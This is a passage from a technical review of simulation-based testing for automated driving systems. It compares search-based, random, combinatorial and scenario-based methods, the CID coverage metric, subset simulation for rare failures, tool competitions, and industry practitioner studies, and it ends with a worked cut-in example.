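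For example, once the search has found a collision at 9 m/s, a collision at walking pace (1 m/s) is dominated, however different its cause. The algorithm becomes less likely to build new tests from the slower collision and will probably drop it from the population.

The count of dimensions does not fully support the last step. A line down the middle of a narrow strip has fewer dimensions than the strip but passes close to every point in it. A set of 2,000 random tests is a collection of separate points, so it has even fewer dimensions than a curve. Coverage depends on how far the failing tests lie from the nearest one that the search found, and the argument does not establish that distance.

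### Measuring coverage of the failure region

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati measure this distance with a quantity they call Coverage Inverted Distance (CID). The tester first runs a grid of tests over the whole search space and keeps the failing ones as a reference set, Z. If A is the set of failures that a search found, then

CID(A, Z) = (1 / |Z|) × Σ d(z, A),

where the sum covers every test z in the reference set and d(z, A) is the distance from z to the nearest test in A. This is the version used in their experiments, with ordinary straight-line distance. A lower value is better, and 0 means that the search found every failing test on the grid.

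Suppose only the car's speed varies, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the grid finds failures at 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The first two come from the fault at walking pace and the other three from late detection.

| Failures found by the search | Distance from each reference test | CID |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tests, all at 0.9 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.36 |
| Two tests, at 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.06 |

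Adding another thousand failures at 0.9 would leave the first value at 0.36. Unlike CID, an older measure from Nabhan and colleagues (2019) needs a fixed distance limit. It is the share of reference tests that have a found failure within that limit. With a limit of 0.1, the hundred tests cover 40% of the reference set and the two tests cover all of it. With a limit of 0.05, the shares drop to 20% and 40%.

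CID depends on how the tester scales the variables, since there is no natural way to equate one second of delay with 1 m/s of speed. It also gives large failure regions more weight, so a search can have an excellent score and miss a fault entirely. If 98 of 100 reference tests belong to one fault and the search found all of them, while the other two belong to another fault and are each at a distance of 0.7, CID is only 0.014.

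The need for a grid also limits CID to small problems. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati recommend CID for comparing algorithms during development, not for measuring how well a system has been tested. Their largest grid had 15,625 tests, and the paper gives two different times for running it, 43 hours and 86.8 hours.

### Valet parking and handwritten digits

The study compared three Pareto searches with random testing. The first was NSGA-II. The second was a diversified version of NSGA-II that added an objective rewarding distance from earlier tests and, in each generation, replaced the most dominated tests with random ones. The third was OMOPSO, a swarm algorithm in which each test moves through the search space, drawn towards good tests that it or the others have found.

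One system under test was an industrial valet-parking system in the simulator Prescan. The search varied the car's speed (up to 3 m/s), the speed of a pedestrian who stepped out from behind an object, and when the pedestrian started moving. Each search had a budget of 2,000 tests, which NSGA-II split into 50 generations of 40, and the researchers ran every method ten times. They used three increasingly strict definitions of failure, which required the car to be closer to the pedestrian or moving faster. The table shows the size of each failure region on the grid and the mean CID.

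| Failure rule | Failing grid tests | Random | NSGA-II | Diversified NSGA-II | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 558 (3.6%) | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Medium | 90 (0.6%) | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strict | 62 (0.4%) | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

The other system was a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The search distorted images of the digit 5 by moving points on the curves that draw it, until the network classified the image as another digit with high confidence. Each search ran 1,000 tests, and the researchers used 20 different images. The failure regions covered between 18.1% and 26.6% of the grid, much more than in valet parking.

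Random testing covered the failure region significantly better than NSGA-II and OMOPSO in 11 of 12 comparisons. The difference was not significant for NSGA-II with the strict parking rule. Diversification reduced NSGA-II's gap to random testing by 60.6% for parking and 43.7% for digits, or 52.1% on average. The diversified search was still significantly worse than random testing in four of six comparisons and was never better.

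NSGA-II found by far the most failures. In one search with the loose parking rule, it found 429, compared with 137 for the diversified version, 89 for random testing and 57 for OMOPSO. Plots of these failures show NSGA-II's packed closely together and those from random testing spread across the region.

NSGA-II also found its first failure sooner than random testing, after an average of 1.5 iterations compared with five under the loose rule, and 3.4 compared with ten under the strict rule. The size of the lead under the loose rule is doubtful, because at a failure rate of 3.6%, random testing should need about 28 tests to find a failure. That is less than one iteration if an iteration has 40 tests, as in NSGA-II.

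These experiments do not test the dimension argument directly, because the argument concerns only the front on which the search converges. The researchers calculated CID from all the failures found during a search, including those that later generations discarded. The results show that the whole search stayed in a small part of the failure region, which is more useful for a tester to know.

Search again did better than random testing when Sorokin and Kerscher counted failures by their distinct fitness values. On a valet-parking system with nearly the same ranges, their classifier-guided search found more than three times as many. That search was more elaborate than plain NSGA-II, so the results do not contradict each other. But distinct fitness values are weak evidence of distinct conditions, because two collisions at different distances and speeds can come from almost identical tests.

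### Failures at exactly zero, and very rare failures

The second premise of the Pareto argument does not hold for some common test oracles. In OpenSBT's pedestrian example, a run fails if the distance is exactly zero and the car is moving. Only the speed can vary among failing runs, so their fitness values form a line even though there are two objectives. Tang and colleagues also require a distance of zero for a collision. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati consider the premise harmless because many published oracles satisfy it.

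In the OpenSBT example, the conclusion holds even without the premise. A collision at 22 m/s, the top speed in the search space, has the best possible value on both objectives, so it dominates every test with different objective values. The Pareto front is therefore a single point, and all slower collisions lie outside it.

The conclusion fails with other objectives. If an engineer replaces speed with the smallest time to collision, both values are zero for every collision, so no collision dominates another. The front is still a single point, but every test in the failure region maps to it. The argument therefore does not imply that the search must miss part of the region. However, NSGA-II has no means of spreading the search across the region, because it measures crowding by fitness values, which are identical here.

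The case for random testing is weaker when failures are very rare. In the parking experiment, NSGA-II's mean CID was 3.2 times that of random testing with the loose rule, but only 1.6 times with the strict one. If one test in 100,000 failed, 2,000 random tests would have a 98% chance of finding no failures, in which case their coverage would be zero. A search with a good fitness function might still find some. The grid of 15,625 tests would probably contain no failures either, so nobody could use it to measure the difference.

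A tester can therefore use a search to find a failure and random tests to explore around it. Sorokin and Kerscher's tool already does this, although its classifier needs some failures to train on.

### Rewarding variety

The extra objective in the diversified NSGA-II comes from novelty search. Pure novelty search rewards a test only for being unlike earlier ones and has no fitness function for danger. The tool keeps an archive of tests and measures each candidate's distance to it. In the parking experiment, a test entered the archive only if it was at least 0.29 away from every test already there.

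Pure novelty search spreads over the whole search space, so it cannot steer towards failures. DeepJanus, a 2020 tool by Riccio and Tonella, combines novelty with fitness to find the boundary of the failure region. With this combination, the search has no fixed Pareto front to converge on, because a test becomes less novel as the archive grows around it. The lack of a fixed front may be why diversification helped.

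Feature maps, such as the earlier one that sorts roads by curvature and number of turns, define variety by features that people can understand. An engineer can see from such a map, for example, that the system fails on sharp bends and has not been tested on long, winding roads. DeepHyperion (2021) uses a feature map to select the tests from which it builds new ones.

The map covers only the features someone chose. If speed is not among them, failures at 5 m/s and 20 m/s on the same road share a cell. An empty cell may represent either an untested road or an impossible one. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati add that the share of filled cells does not measure the share of actual failures the search has found.

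Tang and colleagues define variety by how a violation came about. Their tool, Causal-Fuzzer (2025), divides the area within 50 metres of the ego vehicle into 32 sections and records which ones contain another vehicle at each moment. It also records whether the ego vehicle is accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right or holding its course, and which vehicle caused any collision. From these records, it builds a graph linking positions and actions to violations. A run counts as new if its links differ from those of earlier runs.

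The tool also uses the graph to choose what to change. A vehicle with strong links to the ego vehicle's actions is more likely to get a new route or speed than one driving past in the opposite direction.

Tang and colleagues tested Apollo in four traffic situations, running each method twice for ten hours in each situation. The table gives averages. A combination is a distinct set of links between positions, actions and a violation.

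| Method | Violations | Distinct combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 36.4 | 6.8 |
| DoppelTest, which runs several cars with the same driving system | 42.4 | 5.5 |
| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 | 12.9 |

DoppelTest found almost six times as many violations as random testing but no more combinations. Causal-Fuzzer found more of both, although it found nearly eight violations for each combination. The paper reports a 134% increase in diversity over the best competing method, but that figure is based on a comparison with DoppelTest, which found 5.5 combinations. AV-Fuzzer found 6.8, and the increase over that is 91%.

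The tool's method of choosing which vehicles to change seems to have contributed more than the reward for new links. The tool found 11.0 combinations without the reward, but 7.9 when random changes replaced that method.

It is also uncertain whether each combination has a separate cause. The method that builds the graph assumes continuous random variation, but every variable here is either 0 or 1, so it is safer to interpret a link in the graph as a recurring pattern than as a cause. Some of the collisions were also the other vehicle's fault, and two different patterns may come from the same faulty line of code.

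### Estimating a rare failure in stages

None of these methods estimates how often a system will fail. The direct way is to draw tests from traffic data and count the failures, but this takes a very large number of tests when failures are rare. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, gives the relative error of the estimate as

√((1 − P) / (N × P)),

where P is the probability of failure and N the number of tests. For a failure with a probability of one in 10,000, an error of 10% requires a million tests.

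Subset simulation reaches the rare event through a series of more common ones. Au and Beck developed it for structures such as tall buildings in earthquakes. If F₁ is a mildly dangerous event, F₂ a more dangerous one within it, and so on up to the failure F, then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | F_L).

Each factor is the probability of reaching the next event from the one before. The factors are large enough to estimate with a modest number of tests.

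For the cut-in, the tester could measure danger by the smallest gap between the two cars. The tester draws 1,000 cut-ins from traffic data and simulates them. Suppose the gap falls below 12 metres in only the 100 most dangerous. The estimated probability of a gap below 12 metres is then 0.1, and those 100 cut-ins become the starting points for the next stage.

The algorithm then needs 900 more cut-ins with a gap under 12 metres, in the proportions in which they occur on the road. It takes a starting point and changes its values slightly. It always accepts a new value that is more common in traffic than the old one, and it accepts a value that is half as common half the time. The simulator then runs the changed cut-in. If the gap stays under 12 metres, the changed cut-in joins the sample. Otherwise, the algorithm counts the old one again.

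| Stage | New simulations | Result | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | A tenth fall below 12 m | 0.1 |
| 2 | 900 | A tenth of these fall below 6 m | 0.01 |
| 3 | 900 | A tenth of these fall below 3 m | 0.001 |
| 4 | 900 | A tenth of these fall below 1 m | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 900 | 150 of 1,000 end in a collision | 0.000015 |

The procedure stops when at least a tenth of the sample fails. After 4,600 simulations, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.15, or 15 collisions per million cut-ins. The same number of ordinary draws would produce 0.07 collisions on average. Direct sampling would need about 6.7 million simulations for a 10% error, though the error from 4,600 staged simulations would be larger than 10%.

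Rarer failures require few additional simulations. *SCARCE* (2026), which builds on the method, describes the number of simulations as growing with the logarithm of 1/P, while the number needed for direct sampling grows with 1/P. In the cut-in example, a failure ten times as rare takes one more stage of 900 simulations, whereas direct sampling would need another 60 million.

Zuev demonstrates the method on a simple mathematical problem with a known failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Using 1,000 samples per stage and 9,100 in total, the method estimated the probability at 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 58% too high but the right order of magnitude. Direct sampling with the same number of samples would almost certainly have produced no failures.

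Subset simulation resembles an evolutionary search, since both keep the most dangerous tests and change them. But subset simulation accepts changes according to how common the resulting scenarios are in traffic, which lets it calculate a probability. It therefore needs the same exposure data as any other risk estimate. The standard version also requires independent variables, so a tester must first transform linked quantities such as speed and gap.

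The method can also miss a fault without warning. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, explain that when there are several failure regions, the samples can become trapped in one of them. Suppose nearly all the dangerous cut-ins in the first stage involve short gaps, while a second fault affects long gaps when the sun is low. If the long-gap runs look harmless until the moment of failure, none of them becomes a starting point, and the final estimate leaves out the second fault. Kanjilal and Bect choose the intermediate events so that samples remain in several directions of the search space.

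Practitioners in *From Research to Practice* already use similar techniques and named the large number of scenario parameters as the main difficulty. Zuev's second example worked with 1,000 variables, but danger was their sum, so the failures formed one connected region, and traffic rarely has such a simple structure.

### What a scenario catalogue covers

Running every scenario in a catalogue gives full coverage only at the catalogue's level of detail. One concrete test for each functional scenario covers every listed situation, but almost none of the possible speeds and gaps. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* separates the fixed part of a scenario, such as the road layout and traffic pattern, from the starting positions and behaviour of the road users. A test suite can include every type of junction in the operational design domain and still test each one at a single speed.

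Coverage percentages for parameter ranges depend on how finely the tester divides the ranges. Suppose 500 tests vary the four quantities of the cut-in. With ten classes per quantity, there are 10,000 combinations, and the tests cover at most 5% of them. With five classes, there are 625 combinations, and the tests could cover 80%. With two classes, they could cover all 16. Zhao and colleagues give this arbitrary division as one reason to doubt coverage criteria.

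They also argue that full coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. They measure that risk as the probability of failure per scenario, with scenarios drawn as often as they occur in use. A tester cannot calculate it from a coverage percentage without knowing how often each scenario occurs. Even coverage of a catalogue weighted by traffic can mislead. In the earlier illustration, cut-ins with gaps under 10 metres made up 0.01% of all cut-ins but caused two-thirds of the collisions, so tests covering 99.99% of real cut-ins could miss most of the risk.

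Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither scenario-based testing (in which they include search) nor driving in ordinary traffic is always better, even at finding faults. Driving in ordinary traffic exposes the faults that most often cause failures, which may be the ones most worth fixing.

*From Research to Practice* lists as unresolved what coverage to aim for, how much is achievable, how to measure it, and how it relates to safety. A literature search on the completeness of testing for end-to-end systems returned 159 papers, and the reviewers judged one of them relevant. That paper describes SAFR-AV (2023), a tool that selects recorded scenarios for each driving skill, such as changing lanes, and learns which values occur together in order to generate plausible variations. The practitioners at the car company found the paper highly relevant. The tool makes coverage more systematic, but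 it doesn't establish that the list of skills or the recordings are complete.

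## How the two approaches compare in trials and in industry

Scenario-based and search-based testing need different preparation, and their results support different claims.

| | Scenario-based testing | Search-based testing |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Scenarios from experts, rules, accident reports or recorded traffic, and a test oracle | A logical scenario with ranges, a test oracle, and a fitness function or reward |
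| Who chooses the next test | People or a sampling plan, before the first run | An algorithm, using earlier results |
| Output | A pass or fail for every listed test | Failing tests, often close together |
| Main costs | Collecting, describing and updating scenarios | Writing the fitness function, tuning the algorithm, and running a new search for each version of the system |
| What a failure supports | The system fails in a situation that someone considered relevant | The system fails somewhere within the ranges |
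| What a lack of failures supports | The system can handle the listed tests and, given exposure data, the risk in those situations is probably low | Very little, because the search may have missed the failures |

### Combinatorial tests against a genetic algorithm

In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (2023), the closest thing to a direct trial, Klück, Li and colleagues tested two prototypes of an emergency-braking system in an industrial simulator. All the tests came from one ontology, based on the protocols of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars. A test could include up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians, each with its own position and speed.

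Combinatorial testing is scenario-based because its tests are chosen before the first run. The full grid for the cut-in, with ten values for each of four quantities, has 10,000 tests. Testing every pair of values at least once, such as a 20-metre gap with a speed of 16 m/s, can take as few as 100 tests, because each test covers six pairs. Covering every combination of three values takes at least 1,000 tests.

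For the braking systems, covering all pairs took 978 tests and covering all triples took 21,418. The genetic algorithm started with 40 tests and ran for five generations, searching for tests with a low time to collision. Klück and colleagues pooled six such searches to get a set about as large as the pairwise set, and repeated this ten times for each prototype. They also ran ten random sets of 978 tests.

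The five types of crash were running into the vehicle in front and hitting either of the two pedestrians from the front or the side. The table gives averages for the random and genetic sets.

| Method | Tests per set | Failures, prototype 1 | Crash types, prototype 1 | Failures, prototype 2 | Crash types, prototype 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 978 | 39 | 2.8 | 34 | 3.1 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 970 | 198 | 3.3 | 397 | 3.4 |
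| All pairs | 978 | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| All triples | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |

The genetic algorithm found five times as many failures as random testing on the first prototype and almost twelve times as many on the second, but it found hardly any more types of crash. In the first prototype, most failures involved a pedestrian who came from the right, sometimes from behind parked cars. The algorithm found these collisions early and built new tests from them. It seldom found collisions with the second pedestrian, who crossed from the left in plain view. NSGA-II had the same weakness in the valet-parking experiments.

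The search results also varied widely. On the second prototype, one set contained 109 failures and another 661, so a developer who ran only one search could badly misjudge the system.

The method guarantees that every combination of three listed values appears in some test. This is weaker than the claim by Klück and colleagues that the triples are guaranteed to cover all five crash types. The tests would miss a crash that needs four particular values at once, unless those values happened to occur together. In ordinary software, combinations of up to six values have been enough to expose all faults, but nobody has established the number for driving systems.

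The random baseline may also have been unfair. On the second prototype, 1.3% of the triples ended with the car striking the second pedestrian from the front. At that rate, the 9,780 random tests would have included about 130 such crashes, but there were none. The random sets must have contained a very different mix of situations, perhaps because of how the researchers removed invalid tests. This difference may explain some of the combinatorial method's advantage in crash types.

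The ontology left out roads and weather, and the crash types describe what the car hit, so different types may not correspond to separate faults. The search was also short, at five generations. Klück and colleagues suggest using search during development, when finding failures quickly is useful, and combinatorial tests for the final assessment. This fits their results, although they did not test systems at different stages of development.

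### Tool competitions

Competitions for testing tools also reward variety. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports on six tools that had to generate roads on which a car would leave its lane. The roads were flat, with two lanes and no other traffic. They had to fit on a map 200 metres square and could not cross themselves or turn too sharply.

Each tool tested two driving systems, BeamNG.AI and Dave-2. BeamNG.AI had access to the whole road in advance and drove at up to 70 km/h. It failed if more than 85% of the car was outside the lane. Dave-2, a neural network that steers from camera images, drove at up to 25 km/h and failed if more than 10% of the car was outside the lane. Each tool had six runs against BeamNG.AI and five against Dave-2, with three hours per run.

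To measure diversity, the organisers described each failure by four features: the number of directions the road took, its sharpest curve, the variation in steering, and the car's average position in the lane. They looked only at the 30 metres before and after the failure. They divided each feature into ten intervals, which gave a map of 10,000 cells. A tool's score was the number of cells it filled divided by the number filled by at least one tool.

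CRAG won with 0.222 points across the two drivers, ahead of RIGAA with 0.151 and WOGAN with 0.070. WOGAN generated the most roads, 736 per run against BeamNG.AI, but almost half were invalid. CRAG generated 278 and found nearly twice as many failures as WOGAN.

In 2024, the organisers kept the task and added a second measure of diversity. They grouped similar failures into clusters and calculated what share of the clusters each tool reached and how evenly its failures were spread among them. The new measure and the old map each counted for half the score. Biagiola and Klikovits (2024) report the results in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, with failures given as averages per run.

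| Tool | Failures, BeamNG.AI | Diversity, BeamNG.AI | Failures, Dave-2 | Diversity, Dave-2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 41.2 | 0.29 | 16.8 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| AmbieGenVAE | 48.8 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| OptAngle | 167.2 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

OptAngle found four times as many failures as CRAG against BeamNG.AI but came last because most of them were alike. CRAG combines the two approaches by using combinatorial testing to choose the general layout of a road, then searching for an exact shape that makes the car fail. Its two wins suggest that the combination works well for roads, but neither competition included a random baseline or any other traffic.

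### Competitions in ordering old tests

More recent competitions concern regression suites, the existing tests that developers rerun after each software change. Entrants in 2025 had to select tests from such a suite (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025, *ICST Tool Competition 2025*). In 2026, they had to order the tests so that the failing ones would run first.

The tests for 2026 came from SensoDat, which contains 32,580 roads with known results. Three search tools had generated them, so the competition covered what happens to the products of a search afterwards. The organisers drew suites of 10 to 200 tests at random and scored each ordering by

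APFD = 1 − (sum of the failing tests' positions) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n),

where n is the number of tests and m the number that fail. APFD stands for average percentage of faults detected, although it counts failing tests, several of which may share a fault. If two of ten tests fail and the tool puts them first and third, the score is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. If they come eighth and tenth, it is 0.15.

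*ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for the four entrants at ICST, a software-testing conference. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) covers a parallel competition in which ITEP4SDC was the only entrant.

| Tool | Mean APFD | Simulated time to first failure | Suites ordered successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.50 | 146 s | All |
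| KSERESNET | 0.62 | 78 s | All |
| RTE4SDC | 0.77 | 48 s | All |
| RoadFury | 0.80 | 52 s | All |
| EagleSemble | 0.78 | 46 s | 14.5% |
| ITEP4SDC | 0.79 | 55 s | 14.3% |

All five tools beat random order, but EagleSemble and ITEP4SDC returned no valid order for about six out of seven suites. Their averages cover only the remaining suites, so the comparison with the other tools is unreliable. RoadFury had the best average and always returned a valid order. It brought the first failure forward by only a minute and a half, so it mainly benefits developers who have time to run just part of a suite.

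### Practitioners' views of the research

Competitions cannot show whether a company could use these tools. In *From Research to Practice*, practitioners at one car company assessed 17 papers. The researchers did not name the company, but two of the four work at Volvo Cars.

Four practitioners proposed twelve questions about testing, and a group of five rated them. Two questions about end-to-end driving systems tied for the highest rating, 4.4 out of 5: how their design changes the way a company should test them, and how to argue that the testing is complete. The researchers then chose 17 papers from 1,389. Sixteen present methods for generating critical scenarios, including eight that rely mainly on search or constraints and four that rely mainly on reinforcement learning. At a workshop, 21 practitioners commented on a summary of each paper but did not try the tools.

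The practitioners considered most of the methods relevant. They were interested in EpiTESTER because it could help pick out the critical cases from their growing scenario database. They also liked MARL-OT because the company was moving from fixed tests to traffic that reacts. One paper described placing a pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt to mislead the driving system. The practitioners knew this kind of problem from their own work, where a system could miss pedestrians whose clothes blended into the background. They were less interested in situations where several automated cars block one another, and they doubted that altering individual pixels in a camera image produces anything a real camera would record.

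They also doubted the realism of the simulations themselves, and found it unclear which of a scenario's many parameters the searches varied. Success with the three parameters of OpenSBT's pedestrian crossing is weak evidence that the same algorithm would work with fifty.

Another obstacle was that many of the company's existing test scenarios are logs, or recordings of real drives, which engineers cannot freely search or alter. A tool such as AutoFuzz has to change the speed of a leading car and run the scene again. To do this with a log, someone first has to turn the recorded car into one that the simulator can control, and enable it to react when the ego vehicle behaves differently from the car that made the recording.

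The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing methods. The MORLOT experiments support the need for one, because the original comparison measured collisions differently for the tool and its random baseline. Drivora could serve as such a framework.

### How companies choose their tests

Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, give a broader account of industry, based on interviews with one expert at each of nine companies in six countries. The experts described scenario-based testing as their main approach. They take scenarios from regulations, expert knowledge and recorded driving, and also generate them automatically. The scenarios and pass criteria depend on the function being tested, so they differ between parking and motorway driving, for example.

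The simulator also has to suit the test. A simple one may be enough to test whether the car plans a safe path, but it cannot reveal that a computer is too slow or that a reflection confuses a camera. The companies therefore move between simulation, tests with real hardware, test tracks and public roads, often returning to simulation after a change.

An engineering manager in Belgium warned that scenarios produced by optimisation or AI can be unrealistic or unrepresentative. A tester at a Chinese car maker described adding recorded and generated scenarios to a collection. None of the nine had an established method for deciding when a collection was complete or realistic enough. They used coverage figures, requirements and experience to decide when to stop, and sometimes they ran out of time or equipment. One company released its system in stages, with a mileage target for each.

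Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine experts through existing contacts and did not check their accounts against company records. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the kinds of problems companies have than of how common those problems are. However, the experts agree with the 21 practitioners that search has to fit into a process built around supplied scenarios.

### SafePlanner on Baidu's Apollo

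*SafePlanner* is one such combination. Researchers at the South Korean university KAIST and the Korea Air Force Academy used it to test the planning software in Apollo 7.0. Apollo classifies every situation as one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights. The researchers identified 80 possible transitions between scenes from the code, including staying in the same scene, and could test 30 of them on their maps.

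Combining these transitions with 32 possible behaviours of one other car, such as cutting in from the left while braking, produced 712 starting scenarios. A genetic algorithm then changed the other car's position, manoeuvre and initial speed. The test oracle checked for collisions, a car that stood still too long, and failures to complete the journey or an emergency stop.

Of 20,635 tests, 520 failed. The researchers sorted the failures by hand into 156 groups and then into 15 underlying problems, 14 of them previously unknown. At least 407 of the 520 failures involved no collision, so an oracle that checked only for collisions would have missed most of the failures.

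In one case, the ego vehicle had to cross several lanes to reach its destination. Apollo allows a lane change only if the distance between the lane centres is at most half the combined width of the two lanes plus 0.3 metres. With lanes 3.5 metres wide, the limit is 3.8 metres. The measured distance was 3.88 metres, so Apollo ruled out the lane change and the car got stuck. Getting stuck over an eight-centimetre difference without giving a warning is a defect, whether or not real maps contain such a discrepancy.

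Another failure happened at stop signs. Apollo stops the car by placing a virtual wall in front of it, and later ignores the wall only while in the stop-sign scene. If Apollo recalculated the route just after the front of the car had crossed the stop line, it switched to the lane-following scene, so the wall stayed in place and the car never moved again. A search would be unlikely to find this fault unless its starting scenario combined a stop sign with a change of route.

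The researchers patched four of the 15 problems, and the failures disappeared without apparent side effects. They left the other 11 because fixing them would have required new functions or risked disturbing behaviour that already worked.

They also ran versions of the tool without the structured scenarios, without the genetic algorithm, and without either, for nine hours each. The reported percentages imply these numbers of distinct faults:

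| | No genetic algorithm | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting scenarios | 4 | 7 |
| Structured starting scenarios | 7 | 10 |

Good scenarios and search helped equally, and together they found more faults than either did alone. The numbers are small and apparently come from one run per version, so chance may explain part of the difference. The version with structured scenarios and no genetic algorithm was also still finding new faults after the full tool had stopped.

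This was an academic test of open-source software, so it is not evidence that Baidu itself uses search. The experiments with DENSO and IEE came closer to industrial use, because the companies' engineers took part or confirmed the faults.

### A combined process

Song and colleagues arranged the practices from their interviews into a loop, in which failures and new situations on the road lead to further tests. They have not yet evaluated the whole loop in an industrial project. In the cut-in example, such a loop would use both approaches.

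Recorded traffic provides the ranges of the logical scenario, and UN Regulation No. 157 determines which collisions the system must avoid. An engineer also runs the earlier concrete test, with speeds of 16 and 8 m/s, a starting gap of 30 metres and a sideways speed of 1 m/s.

Suppose a fault delays the system's braking until one second after the other car's wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. In the engineer's test, the wheel reaches that point when the gap is 20.8 metres, and one second later the gap is 12.8 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² then removes the closing speed of 8 m/s while the gap shrinks by another 5.3 metres. The system passes with 7.5 metres to spare, so the test doesn't expose the fault.

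**Searching within the ranges.** The search tries other values and moves towards slower lane changes, because these leave smaller gaps. At 0.5 m/s, the lowest sideways speed in the range, the wheel takes 2.3 seconds to reach the same point, and the gap has shrunk to 11.6 metres. When the system starts to brake, only 3.6 metres remain, and the cars collide with a closing speed of

√(8² − 2 × 6 × 3.6) = 4.6 m/s.

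The time to collision at the regulation's measuring point was 1.45 seconds. This is above the limit of 1.02 seconds, so the system should have avoided the crash.

A list of tests could have exposed this fault only if someone had thought to include a slow lane change at about this distance. A fine grid of tests would also find it when only two parameters vary, but with many more parameters the tester needs search, or random sampling if failures are common enough.

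The search could test 0.5 m/s only because the range it was given included that speed. It also cannot determine how often drivers change lanes this slowly or which collisions the law requires the system to avoid.

To check the failure, the tester reruns the collision several times, preferably in a second simulator as well, and then maps it by running new tests under similar conditions. In these tests, the system has collisions it should avoid when the starting gap is between 26.5 and 31.7 metres at a sideways speed of 0.5 m/s, and between 17.3 and 22.5 metres at 1 m/s. This pattern is much more useful to an engineer than a single crash because it points to a late reaction at any sideways speed.

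Suppose the engineers shorten the delay to 0.35 seconds, and the car now avoids the collision with 3.5 metres to spare. They add the failed test to the regression suite, along with a few tests from both ranges of gaps. They should also add scenes in which a car drifts towards the marking and returns to its lane, because a system that reacts faster may brake unnecessarily.

Stored tests can stop detecting the faults they were saved for when the system changes. For example, if a new version keeps a longer distance from the car ahead, a stored cut-in test may become harmless, and the system would pass even if the old fault had returned. Engineers therefore need to check that the dangerous situation still occurs, and run a new search after large changes.

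Some failures also appear only occasionally, and the experts at the nine companies had no general way to reproduce them. One senior engineer added that a neural network can behave differently after it is converted to run on the car's computer, so the company tests the converted network in simulation again. The regression suite therefore has to run on both the converted network and the developers' version.

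Passing the regression suite is weak evidence of safety on the road because the engineers used those same tests to repair the system. To estimate the remaining risk from cut-ins, they need exposure data and cut-in scenarios that they did not use in the repair.
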